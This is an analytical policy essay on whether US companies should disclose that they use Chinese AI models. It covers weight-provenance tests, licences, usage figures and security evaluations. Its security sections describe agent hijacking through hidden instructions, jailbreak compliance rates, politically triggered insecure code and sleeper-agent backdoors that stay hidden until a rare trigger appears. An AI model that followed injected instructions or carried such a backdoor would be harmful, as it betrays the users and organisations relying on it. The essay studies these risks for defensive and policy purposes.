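Someone who has both sets of weights can fairly easily tell whether one model was built from the other. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Further training usually changes a model's weights much less than starting again would. An investigator can line up the weights of the two models and measure how closely they match. A close match across billions of numbers is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence.

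Someone could try to hide the connection by rearranging parts of the model so that its weights no longer matched the original's but its answers stayed the same. An investigator can often undo this by looking for the arrangement that best matches the original. Access is a bigger obstacle, because Anysphere does not publish Composer 2's weights. The government would have to make the company hand them over or let a body such as CAISI compare them in private.

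An investigator who can't inspect a model directly has to work from its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* describes the usual situation, in which the tester has full access to the original model but may be able to reach the suspect model only through an API. The method extracts a "fingerprint", a distinctive pattern of behaviour, from the original and checks whether the suspect model still has it.

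But further training, or the instructions a company adds to every request, can make the pattern harder to detect. *Stemma* (2026) describes a way around this that ignores the exact wording of answers. It sorts them into a limited set of decisions and looks at which inputs lead to which decision. Suppose two models label thousands of borderline customer messages as complaints or questions. Both will get the obvious ones right. If they also label the doubtful ones in nearly the same way, one may well derive from the other, since separately trained models are less likely to agree so closely on those.

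*Stemma* reports that this method separated related from unrelated models better and more consistently than existing ones, across several model families and kinds of adaptation. But a regulator would also need to know how often the method would lead it to accuse a company wrongly, which a comparison with earlier methods doesn't show. If a test wrongly matched unrelated models only 1% of the time, and an agency compared an American model with 100 unrelated Chinese ones, the chance of at least one false match would be about 63%, assuming the errors were independent.

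*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a way to calculate the chance that a match between two models is a coincidence. A model is trained on examples in some order, usually a random one, and retains the later ones slightly better. (A palimpsest is a manuscript with traces of older writing under the new.) In the paper's example, Alice trains a model and suspects that Bob has built his product on it. She checks whether Bob's model predicts her later examples better than her earlier ones. If Bob's model is independent of hers, its results could reflect her random order only by luck.

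Even ten examples can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so an unrelated model has a one in 3.6 million chance of ranking them in exactly Alice's order. Real traces are much fainter, and the test looks for a slight tendency across many examples, but the reasoning is the same. Heavy further training should make the traces fainter still, which could be a problem with a model like Composer 2.

The test also requires Alice's training order, which published weights don't reveal. Moonshot could run the test on Composer 2, but an American agency would need Moonshot's help. A developer can make detection easier by training its model on a secret random string before release and later checking whether other models have learned it, but this too helps Moonshot more than it helps the US government.

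Many models also have more than one ancestor. A company can merge the weights of two models, or fine-tune a model that was already fine-tuned from Qwen. A test that picks only the closest match might identify an American ancestor and miss the Chinese one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reporting a set of likely ancestors. The method is designed to include every true ancestor with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, but this guarantee does not by itself limit how many unrelated models are also included. A company facing a penalty would care more about those false matches than about missed ancestors.

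Researchers have not settled Lambert's question either. The definition in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* covers models made by processing the original's weights. *Stemma* lists distillation, along with fine-tuning and merging, as something that may happen to a model. A regulator would have to decide which models count as related before choosing a test.

The tests would be most useful as an occasional check on what companies report. Anysphere knew it had started from Kimi, so it could have reported this without any statistics. A test would help if a supplier lied or had lost track of its own model's history. Even then, a match would be a good reason to ask for the company's training records before deciding whether to fine it.

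### What the licences already require

Some companies may already have to name a Chinese model under the terms of its licence. A user on Cursor's forum raised this in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, quoting Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5. That licence adds one condition to the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the Kimi name. The condition also applies to products that use "derivative works", so Moonshot had already adopted something like the inherited-weights definition.

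The user asked why Cursor had not done this. Cursor sold for $60 billion in August, so it was very probably earning more than $20 million a month ($240 million a year) in March. But it got the model through Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement that may have replaced the public terms. Moonshot also said the use was authorised, which makes a breach less likely. In May, Digital Applied described the attribution question as publicly unresolved.

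Other Chinese developers require less. DeepSeek released V3.1 under the ordinary MIT licence, and Alibaba released its open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Both licences require anyone who distributes copies to keep certain notices with them, but neither requires a company to tell users of a service that it runs on the model. If Airbnb's assistant uses one of those Qwen models, the licence doesn't require Airbnb to tell its guests.

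DoorDash's internal code review would probably also fall outside a condition like K2.5's, since DoorDash does not sell it. Newer terms need not affect a company that has already downloaded an older model, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explained.

The Kimi condition shows that a large company can name a model on its product without much technical difficulty. Moonshot presumably wants the name there as advertising, whereas the officials in the Reuters story hope the same information will discourage companies from using Chinese models. Moonshot can also waive its condition in a private deal, so customers can't rely on the licence to find out which model Cursor uses.

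## Whether a Chinese model on American servers is still a risk

If Airbnb disclosed which version of Qwen its assistant uses and that an American cloud company runs it, a guest might reasonably ask what risks remained. Critics of Chinese models raise four: data could reach China, attackers or malicious users could use the model for their own purposes, its answers could favour Beijing, and its developer could have trained it to misbehave when given a secret signal.

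American hosting removes most of the risk that data reaches China, but the other risks come from the weights.

### Data reaching China

Even *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, in Just Security, accepts that no data flows to China when a model runs entirely on American hardware, so Alibaba would have no messages to give Chinese intelligence.

The essay also accepts that nobody in Beijing can manipulate the API when the model runs on American servers. A company that sends its requests to Alibaba's servers has to trust that the model won't change after the company has tested it. A downloaded model changes only when the company replaces it, so the test results stay valid for longer.

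Some risk to data remains because many assistants now do more than answer questions. If Airbnb let the model send emails or open web pages, an attacker who gained control of it could make it send booking details anywhere, including China. The danger would depend mainly on how easily strangers can fool the model, though Airbnb could prevent much of it by limiting which addresses the software may contact.

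### Instructions hidden in the data

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account or a programming environment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing its job. DoorDash's code-review system could encounter such instructions in code its engineers copied from a public website.

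In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

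It also includes a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates", which might raise doubts about whether CAISI found what its department wanted. But CAISI's later results were much more favorable to a Chinese model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI gave each agent a simulated office and tried to make it carry out four malicious tasks by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. For every combination of model, task and hiding place, it used separate examples to choose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then used that attack in the real test. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

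CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. This test was narrower, with one malicious task, one place to hide the attack and five runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The comparison models in CAISI's security and misuse tests included Kimi K2.6, which DoorDash uses to review code.

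Two Chinese models therefore got very different results, and the word "Chinese" on a notice would tell a customer little about this risk.

Some of the gap between the Chinese and American models may come from how CAISI tested them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no extra protection, as a company hosting them itself might. It tested the American models with the safeguards their developers give the public, including classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests. But classifiers designed to catch questions about biology or hacking may not do much against an instruction to forward an email, so they probably explain less of the gap in hijacking than in misuse.

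A company that deploys the model can add its own protections. Airbnb could screen incoming messages, let the agent change only the current guest's booking, and have an employee approve large refunds. The last two would limit the damage even if an attacker hijacked the agent. CAISI did not test arrangements like these.

### Requests for help with crime

Users can also misuse a model directly by asking it for help with a crime. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes get around this by rewording the request, which is known as a jailbreak. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and faking romances for money.

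GLM-5.2's results were mixed. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, both on their own and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and it refused most of them. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the request wasn't openly criminal. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

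Its successor's safeguards look weaker, at least in a competitor's tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude.

The July assessment of Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American CAISI dealt almost entirely with how well the model could attack computers. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes two tests. The testers switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

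The first test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with credit for partial progress towards a working exploit. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven of 10. Because K3 made only 10 attempts, its true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The network also had no active defenders.

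K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That is worrying for anyone a criminal might attack with K3, whether or not DoorDash uses the model. CAISI also points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong. This applies equally to American open models.

A company that deploys a model has more limited reasons to care about this kind of misuse. If Airbnb's public chatbot wrote scam emails on request, it would embarrass the company, but Airbnb could add a filter. A code-review tool that only DoorDash's engineers can use is much less exposed to such misuse, though it could still be hijacked.

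CAISI's five reports up to August covered different risks.

| Main model and date of report | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Political narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI, July 2026 | No | Hacking only | No |

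The DeepSeek V4 Pro report measured ability and cost, and CAISI (2026) concluded that the model trailed the leading American models by about eight months. UK AISI has also tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro for hacking ability. These tests would do little to help a company decide whether K3 is safe to put in its own products, because the official assessment has no hijacking results.

### Political slant

Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. The effects of that training remain in the weights wherever the model runs. According to Just Security, a Chinese model on an American server can still produce answers that deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as settled.

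In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The language of the question mattered even more for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that the model agreed with an average of about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so these percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

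CAISI's five reports don't show this alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages, although the essay in Just Security says CAISI has found that. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528, and CAISI called Kimi relatively uncensored in English. None of the three reports from 2026 includes a political test.

Together, three European assessments found that content controls in leading Chinese models reach well beyond China's domestic politics and affect answers about European subjects. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when discussing Estonia's security, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe. CEPA also describes the other two assessments, an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome and a study funded by Sweden's Psychological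 Defence Agency.

Further training can change a model's answers. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) described researchers who asked a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. It replied that there was no evidence the camps existed. A second model, distilled from the first, said evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Thomson Reuters' claim that its retraining made Qwen more neutral is therefore plausible, but only a test of the retrained version could confirm it.

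American models are also exposed to Beijing's influence because their developers train them on text from the web. According to Fortune (2026), researchers writing in *Nature* found more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, and used them to study Chinese media. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. That suggests the models were trained on the material, though a model can complete a slogan without favoring the Communist Party's position when someone asks about Taiwan.

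American developers can also build their own slant into a model. Uren (2025) compared DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*.

None of this is likely to matter to a guest who wants to move her stay by two days. It could matter if she asked in Chinese about Taiwan's status before booking a flat in Taipei, and it would matter a great deal in a product that summarises news.

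### Politics and insecure code

Two security companies have examined whether political training also affects the quality of the programs that models write. Both found an effect, but it was smaller or less certain than politicians have suggested.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, without the filters in DeepSeek's own app or API. The results therefore apply to a company that downloads the model and runs it unmodified. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a background instruction. One version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a phrase unrelated to the task, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model.

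R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction had no added phrase. When the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or eight more flawed programs in every hundred.

That figure comes from 250 responses to one version of the instruction. By a rough calculation that treats the responses as independent, one or two of the other 120 versions would show an increase that large by chance even if no phrase had any effect. The broader pattern is better evidence. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

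Another AI model graded the code. A human checked 85 of its grades and found that it had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time. CrowdStrike ran the tests on two Western open models as well as on expensive closed products.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it wrote a plan for a full answer in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so an outside filter could not have caused the refusals.

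CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and it often showed stronger biases than R1. A disclosure rule based on inherited weights would count that model as American. In Albergotti's example, by contrast, the distilled model dropped the censorship, so a model's ancestry is not enough to predict its behaviour.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike sells security software, including protection for AI systems, so it benefits if customers worry about AI systems. But it published its method in some detail and was cautious in explaining the cause.

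*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the large government contractor Booz Allen, makes bolder claims. In May, Booz Allen tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It compared the code they wrote after a neutral instruction with the code they wrote when the words "for a United States federal agency" were added.

With those words, Qwen's vulnerability score rose by 130%, MiniMax's by 20% and DeepSeek's by 5%, according to Fox News. Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. CrowdStrike measured the share of programs with flaws, so its results are not comparable with these changes in score.

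The figure for Qwen is large enough to take seriously. The others are harder to judge, because Booz Allen's technical appendix gives no margins of error. It reports 3,389 test runs, but refusals left only 1,016 with a vulnerability score. If those were divided evenly, each model had about 200, spread over several tasks and many instructions, so a 5% change could easily be noise.

The refusals could also distort the comparison. If a model refused the harder tasks for one kind of user but attempted them for another, the two sets of scored programs would differ in difficulty.

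The study had a good test for political refusals. Booz Allen asked the models for tools that would help the US government deal with China, such as software to detect Chinese hackers, and for matching tools aimed at Russia. If a model refused only the China requests, a general rule against military or police work could not explain the refusals. The appendix says the Chinese models refused the China requests "in all cases", but its own chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%, and one as low as 2%.

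It is also unclear how much of this applies to local hosting. The main report lists both cloud and locally hosted access among the conditions it varied, but a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online and had not downloaded them. If so, a provider's filters or instructions could have affected the results. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox that models used this way may be more prone to bias.

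Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that real government programmers would not tell the model who they work for, and that there was too little evidence to generalise about Chinese models. Heim, who found the study credible, said a coding agent may learn the employer anyway, because it reads whole projects and a copyright notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it. Still, he thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice".

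Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. It also says that the country needs better ways to evaluate foreign models, and that the company has "invested in the expertise, tools, and tradecraft" to do so. Booz Allen could therefore earn money from the testing it recommends.

Senator Tom Cotton relied on this study when he told the Commerce Department that Chinese models write worse code "when the user is American". The published figures don't support a claim that broad, because they cover a user who appears to work for a federal agency. Booz Allen also tried instructions mentioning an American bank, a drug company and a power-grid operator, but it published no separate results for them. The broader claim does appear in passing in its report, which says the problem arises when a developer "appears to be in the United States". CrowdStrike also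 tested "based in the USA" and did not name it among the phrases that made R1's code less secure.

The study is an even worse fit for Cotton's main example, defence contractors' use of Cursor. Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor's Composer 2 is built on, was the only Chinese model whose code got no worse for the federal agency. Cursor has since trained it much further, so the result may not apply to Composer 2, but nothing in Booz Allen's figures suggests that Cursor writes worse code for Americans.

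### Planted backdoors

If a developer had deliberately trained a model to write weak code for federal agencies, that would be a backdoor. Researchers have shown that such backdoors are possible. Heim described an Anthropic paper in which a model behaved normally until it encountered a particular condition, such as a certain year, and then wrote insecure code. Researchers call such models "sleeper agents".

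Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberately planted backdoor in a major Chinese model. Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose. It also saw no backdoors in the programs the models wrote, though that is different from a backdoor in the model itself. Heim thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers. Both Heim and CrowdStrike saw the weaker code as a side effect of political training.

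An audit can't rule out a backdoor, even when the weights are public. Anyone can inspect the weights, but no one can yet read them like an ordinary program to find everything the model will do. Testers mostly have to try different inputs and see what happens. If one in a billion random requests contained the trigger, a tester who sent as many as CrowdStrike sent R1 would have about a one in 33,000 chance of including it.

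Testing is much better at finding common triggers than rare ones. If Qwen wrote sabotaged code whenever a project mentioned an American company, ordinary users would probably have noticed by now. A rare trigger phrase known only to an attacker could go undetected for years.

CAISI's duties include assessing foreign systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. But its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not describe any tests for backdoors.

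An American model could have a backdoor too, planted by an employee or by an outsider who tampered with the training data, and customers of a closed model can't examine its weights. The argument for worrying more about Alibaba or Moonshot is that Beijing has legal power over them, however well their models score on tests.

The possible damage depends heavily on what the model is used for. If DoorDash used a backdoored model to sort its email, it could end the problem by replacing the model. A defence contractor that had used the same model to write software would also have to find and repair any compromised code the model had written.

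## How far American companies rely on Chinese models

A hidden flaw in Qwen would matter far more if thousands of American companies ran it than if a few dozen did, but nobody has counted how many do. Politicians and reporters mostly rely on figures from one marketplace and one download site, and often quote those figures as if they covered the whole economy.

### What OpenRouter's figures cover

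Reuters took its October ranking, in which the three most-used models were Chinese, from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Developers can write software once and then send requests to hundreds of models, and OpenRouter passes each request to a company that hosts the chosen model. More than five million developers were using OpenRouter by late 2025, according to *State of AI*, a study of its traffic by the venture capital firm a16z.

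The whole OpenRouter marketplace was handling more than a trillion tokens a day at that point, roughly an eighth of the about 8.6 trillion a day that OpenAI's API averaged in October 2025.

The claim that Chinese models rose from 1% to 30% of the world's AI workloads comes from the same study, which measured their share of tokens on OpenRouter, not of all AI use. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* is typical of how the number was reported. The data also included customers outside the United States, which had the largest share of the tokens, followed by Singapore, Germany and China.

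OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because the service is most useful to people who want to compare models and switch to a cheaper one. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter's data therefore probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. But the data also omits Chinese models that companies run on their own machines, as Thomson Reuters runs Qwen, or rent directly from a host such as Amazon. It is hard to say which effect is bigger.

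OpenRouter points out that models differ in how much text they produce and in how they divide it into tokens. A model that uses more tokens for the same work therefore ranks higher. Low prices have a similar effect. Suppose customers spend $1,000 on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $1,000 on Kimi K2.5. At the January 2026 prices that Luong gives, $4.81 and $1.20 per million tokens, they would get about 208 million tokens from GPT-5.2 and 833 million from Kimi, so Kimi would account for half of the spending but 80% of the tokens.

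Chinese open models made up more than 50% of OpenRouter's usage by the summer of 2026, up from "a small fraction" in March, according to Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. The March figure is hard to reconcile with another study's figure of nearly 30% in 2025, unless their share collapsed over the winter or the two studies counted differently. Asplund also estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheaper models spread, so revenue grew less than token usage.

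### Downloads

Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%, according to Stanford HAI. In November 2026, the House committees cited a Chinese share of 41% for the preceding year.

That is a large increase even if the two sources counted a little differently. But downloads don't measure how much companies use a model. One company might download a model and try it only once, while Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it for 80,000 exchanges a day.

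Sales figures can also be a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models, because a company can use open weights without paying the developer, as IANS pointed out.

### The claim about startups

In his July letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Cotton cited Luong's paper and wrote that "nearly 80% of U.S. startups build applications on Chinese models". The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, an article about the same paper, attributed the figure only to "some estimates" and applied it to AI startups, whereas Cotton's version would cover all U.S. startups.

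The number is much easier to believe if it describes only startups that use open models, since Chinese models are popular in that group. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of the new modified models that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model.

If that is what the 80% means, the share of all startups using Chinese open models is 80% of the share using any open models. In the survey in the startups' July letter, nearly half of the founders who responded used open models, which would put the figure at nearly 40%. But founders who depended on open models may have been more likely to respond. If only a quarter of startups used open models, the figure would be 20%.

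Either would still be a lot of companies, but Cotton's figure would be two to four times too high. His figure would also include a startup that uses Qwen for one minor task and Claude for everything else.

### Who uses what

Individual cases are better evidence, although they mostly come from companies that chose to talk or that Congress investigated.

| User | Chinese model | Task | Reason given |
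|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Qwen | Answering guests and hosts, summarising support cases | Cost and speed |
| DoorDash | Kimi K2.6, among others | Lower-level work in code review | Lower cost and a better score on its own test |
| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 | Not reported | Lower cost for comparable quality |
| Lindy, a startup | DeepSeek | Not reported | Rising AI bills |
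| Federal Register website | Qwen | Searching public comments on proposed rules | None |

The committees' letter to Airbnb mentioned reports that the company had preferred Qwen to American models for its cost and speed, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The Coinbase and Lindy examples come from CNBC's reporting, which Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* summarises. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had posted about the two models himself. The reason given in the table is CNBC's general explanation for why American companies choose Chinese models.

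In cases where the task is known, American companies mostly use Chinese models for routine, high-volume work. The main exception is Cursor's Composer 2, which Anysphere sold as a flagship product.

The number of models a company uses can also be a misleading measure of scale. DoorDash's count of 25 Chinese model families includes only those on which it had spent at least $5,000, which puts its total spending on them at $125,000 or more, and possibly far more.

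People discovered the government's own use of a Chinese model by accident. The National Archives runs the Federal Register website, which publishes proposed regulations. AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, reported that the site offered Alibaba's Qwen as one of several ways to search public comments. The tool disappeared on 16 September, around the time people began posting about it on social media. Reuters could not determine when the site added it. A week before the tool disappeared, the FBI accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's models.

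Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the episode "one of the most insane things I've ever seen". The security risk was probably small, because the comments were already public. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said the risk depended on whether American data had left the government's systems for ones that Alibaba controlled. The episode mainly shows how little the government knew about its own software. The FBI's accusation did not prompt another federal agency to check its website, so a private company could easily overlook a Chinese model too.

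One large supplier could quickly increase American companies' reliance on Chinese models. Cotton wrote that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork, one of its AI products for businesses. If Microsoft went ahead, many companies might begin using a Chinese model without deciding to.

### What switching would cost

In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' general index, but GPT-5.2 cost about four times as much, based on Luong's prices. Those prices assume that a customer sends three tokens for every one the model generates.

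If each of Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges and 250,000 daily summaries took 5,000 tokens, the company would use 1.65 billion tokens a day. That would cost about $1,980 at Kimi's price and $7,940 at GPT-5.2's. The difference over a year would be about $2.2 million.

The 5,000-token figure is a guess, and if the real number were ten times higher, the extra cost would be too. Airbnb also uses Qwen, not Kimi, and OpenAI and Moonshot have both released newer models since January, so the current ratio may be different. Still, the estimate suggests that a company with billions of dollars in revenue could afford to switch its customer service to an American model, though a $2.2 million bill might put a ten-person startup with the same volume of work out of business.

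A company could choose an open American model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection AI's Beam or Meta's Muse Glimmer, instead of a closed one. The price difference might then be much smaller.

Part of the reason is that the design of Chinese models makes them cheap to run. Luong explains that Kimi has about a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them for each token, which saves a great deal of computing. Many American developers build models the same way. Luong also describes Chinese provinces that offer to cut data centres' electricity bills by as much as half, but those subsidies don't lower costs for an American host running Kimi in Virginia. The host charges mainly for its own machines and power.

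American customers who use Chinese models avoid paying much of the cost of developing them. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, with support from state investment funds and subsidised computing. An American developer that gives its weights away needs some other way to cover its development costs. Nvidia can cover them by selling chips, and according to the investor Tunguz, it has committed $26 billion over five years to open models.

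Quality may be a bigger obstacle than price. Bot Mutiny reported that the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the most recent independent ranking the House committees reviewed.

American open models trail Chinese ones, but the size of the gap depends on the test. Stanford HAI compared open models in December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The top American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, ranked below 22 Chinese models. It was 74 points behind the best of them, so under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the Chinese model's answer about 60% of the time. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, only three of those 22 models scored higher than gpt-oss-120b.

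Those results are a year old and don't include Nemotron, Beam or Muse Glimmer. DoorDash would have to try those models on its own code to find out whether they could replace Kimi. It already has a coding test for this, so the experiment need not be expensive.

### Could China cut companies off?

Those who worry about dependence fear that American companies will build their businesses around Chinese models and that Beijing will then raise prices or cut off the supply. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

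In October 2026, China surprised the industry by proposing new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing was making clear that it could stop the flow of models, but was not doing so. According to Engadget, Reuters had already reported that Chinese authorities and companies had discussed keeping domestic AI from being used overseas.

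Other signals suggested that China would keep its models open to foreign users. In a speech that summer, President Xi Jinping said countries should "encourage open-source AI". Sheehan writes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that many specialists were listening for a retreat from that policy and did not hear one. Cutting off foreign users would also damage China's effort to present itself to poorer countries as a more generous supplier of technology than the United States.

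If Beijing banned the release of new weights abroad, DoorDash's code-review system would keep working because the company already has the weights. A company that sent its requests to servers in China, however, could lose access overnight.

DoorDash would not get the next version of Kimi. Unless DoorDash trained its existing copy further, that copy would gradually fall behind competitors' models and lack information about newer programming tools. If researchers found a flaw, Moonshot might not supply a corrected version. The effect would depend on the task. A model that summarises support calls well today will probably still do so in two years, but a two-year-old coding model may be close to useless.

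This is a milder problem than the one the House chairmen describe when they compare Chinese models to Huawei's radios. DoorDash expected a replacement to take up to six months, but even that work could start after a ban, while the old model kept running. The comparison fits better for a business that doesn't know its software contains a Chinese model, because it would have to find the model before replacing it.

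American suppliers don't guarantee access either. When Anthropic withdrew two models under government pressure in June, the companies using them had no copy of the weights to run themselves. Engadget cites a Nikkei Asia report that American companies, including Airbnb and Uber, rushed to adopt Chinese models around the same time. The suspension may have encouraged some of them, but Airbnb first chose a Chinese model in 2025 or earlier.

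A gradual rise in price is more likely than a sudden cut-off. The committees say China's "monetization phase has begun", and Kimi K3's separate terms for large hosts fit that description. But if Moonshot charges much more than a comparable American model costs, customers will leave.

That limit protects American companies only while they have good American models to switch to. If free Chinese weights took so much business that American developers stopped releasing open models, the alternative to Kimi would be a closed model at perhaps four times the price. It therefore makes more sense for the country to worry about dependence than for DoorDash, which can reasonably use the cheapest good model and leave the state of the American industry to others. Nvidia's $26 billion suggests that American developers have not given up on open models yet.

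Many Chinese developers first built their models on an American model, Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI. In September 2025, Qwen, a Chinese model family, overtook Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face.

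## Whether disclosure would change what companies do

DoorDash has little reason of its own to worry about how much the country depends on Moonshot. A disclosure rule would have to create one, and the officials in the Reuters story hoped that publicity would be enough. For the plan to work at Airbnb, some people who saw the company's notice about Qwen would have to mind enough to complain or book elsewhere. Airbnb would switch to an American model if it expected to lose more from their reaction than it saves by using Qwen.

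### From a notice to a different model

Few guests would see a disclosure on a corporate website. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

But even a small reaction from customers might change what a large company does. Suppose two in every thousand guests read Airbnb's notice and one in ten of those booked elsewhere. Airbnb would lose one customer in 5,000, or about $2.2 million a year on its 2024 revenue of about $11 billion. That is about the same as the rough estimate of what Airbnb saves by using a cheap Chinese model instead of GPT-5.2. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, and one in ten is probably too high. Still, the saving is so small relative to Airbnb's size that even a slight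 fear of bad publicity could outweigh it.

A startup that spends much of its budget on AI would need a stronger reason to stop using Chinese AI, unless it depended on a few customers, such as banks, that were nervous about it.

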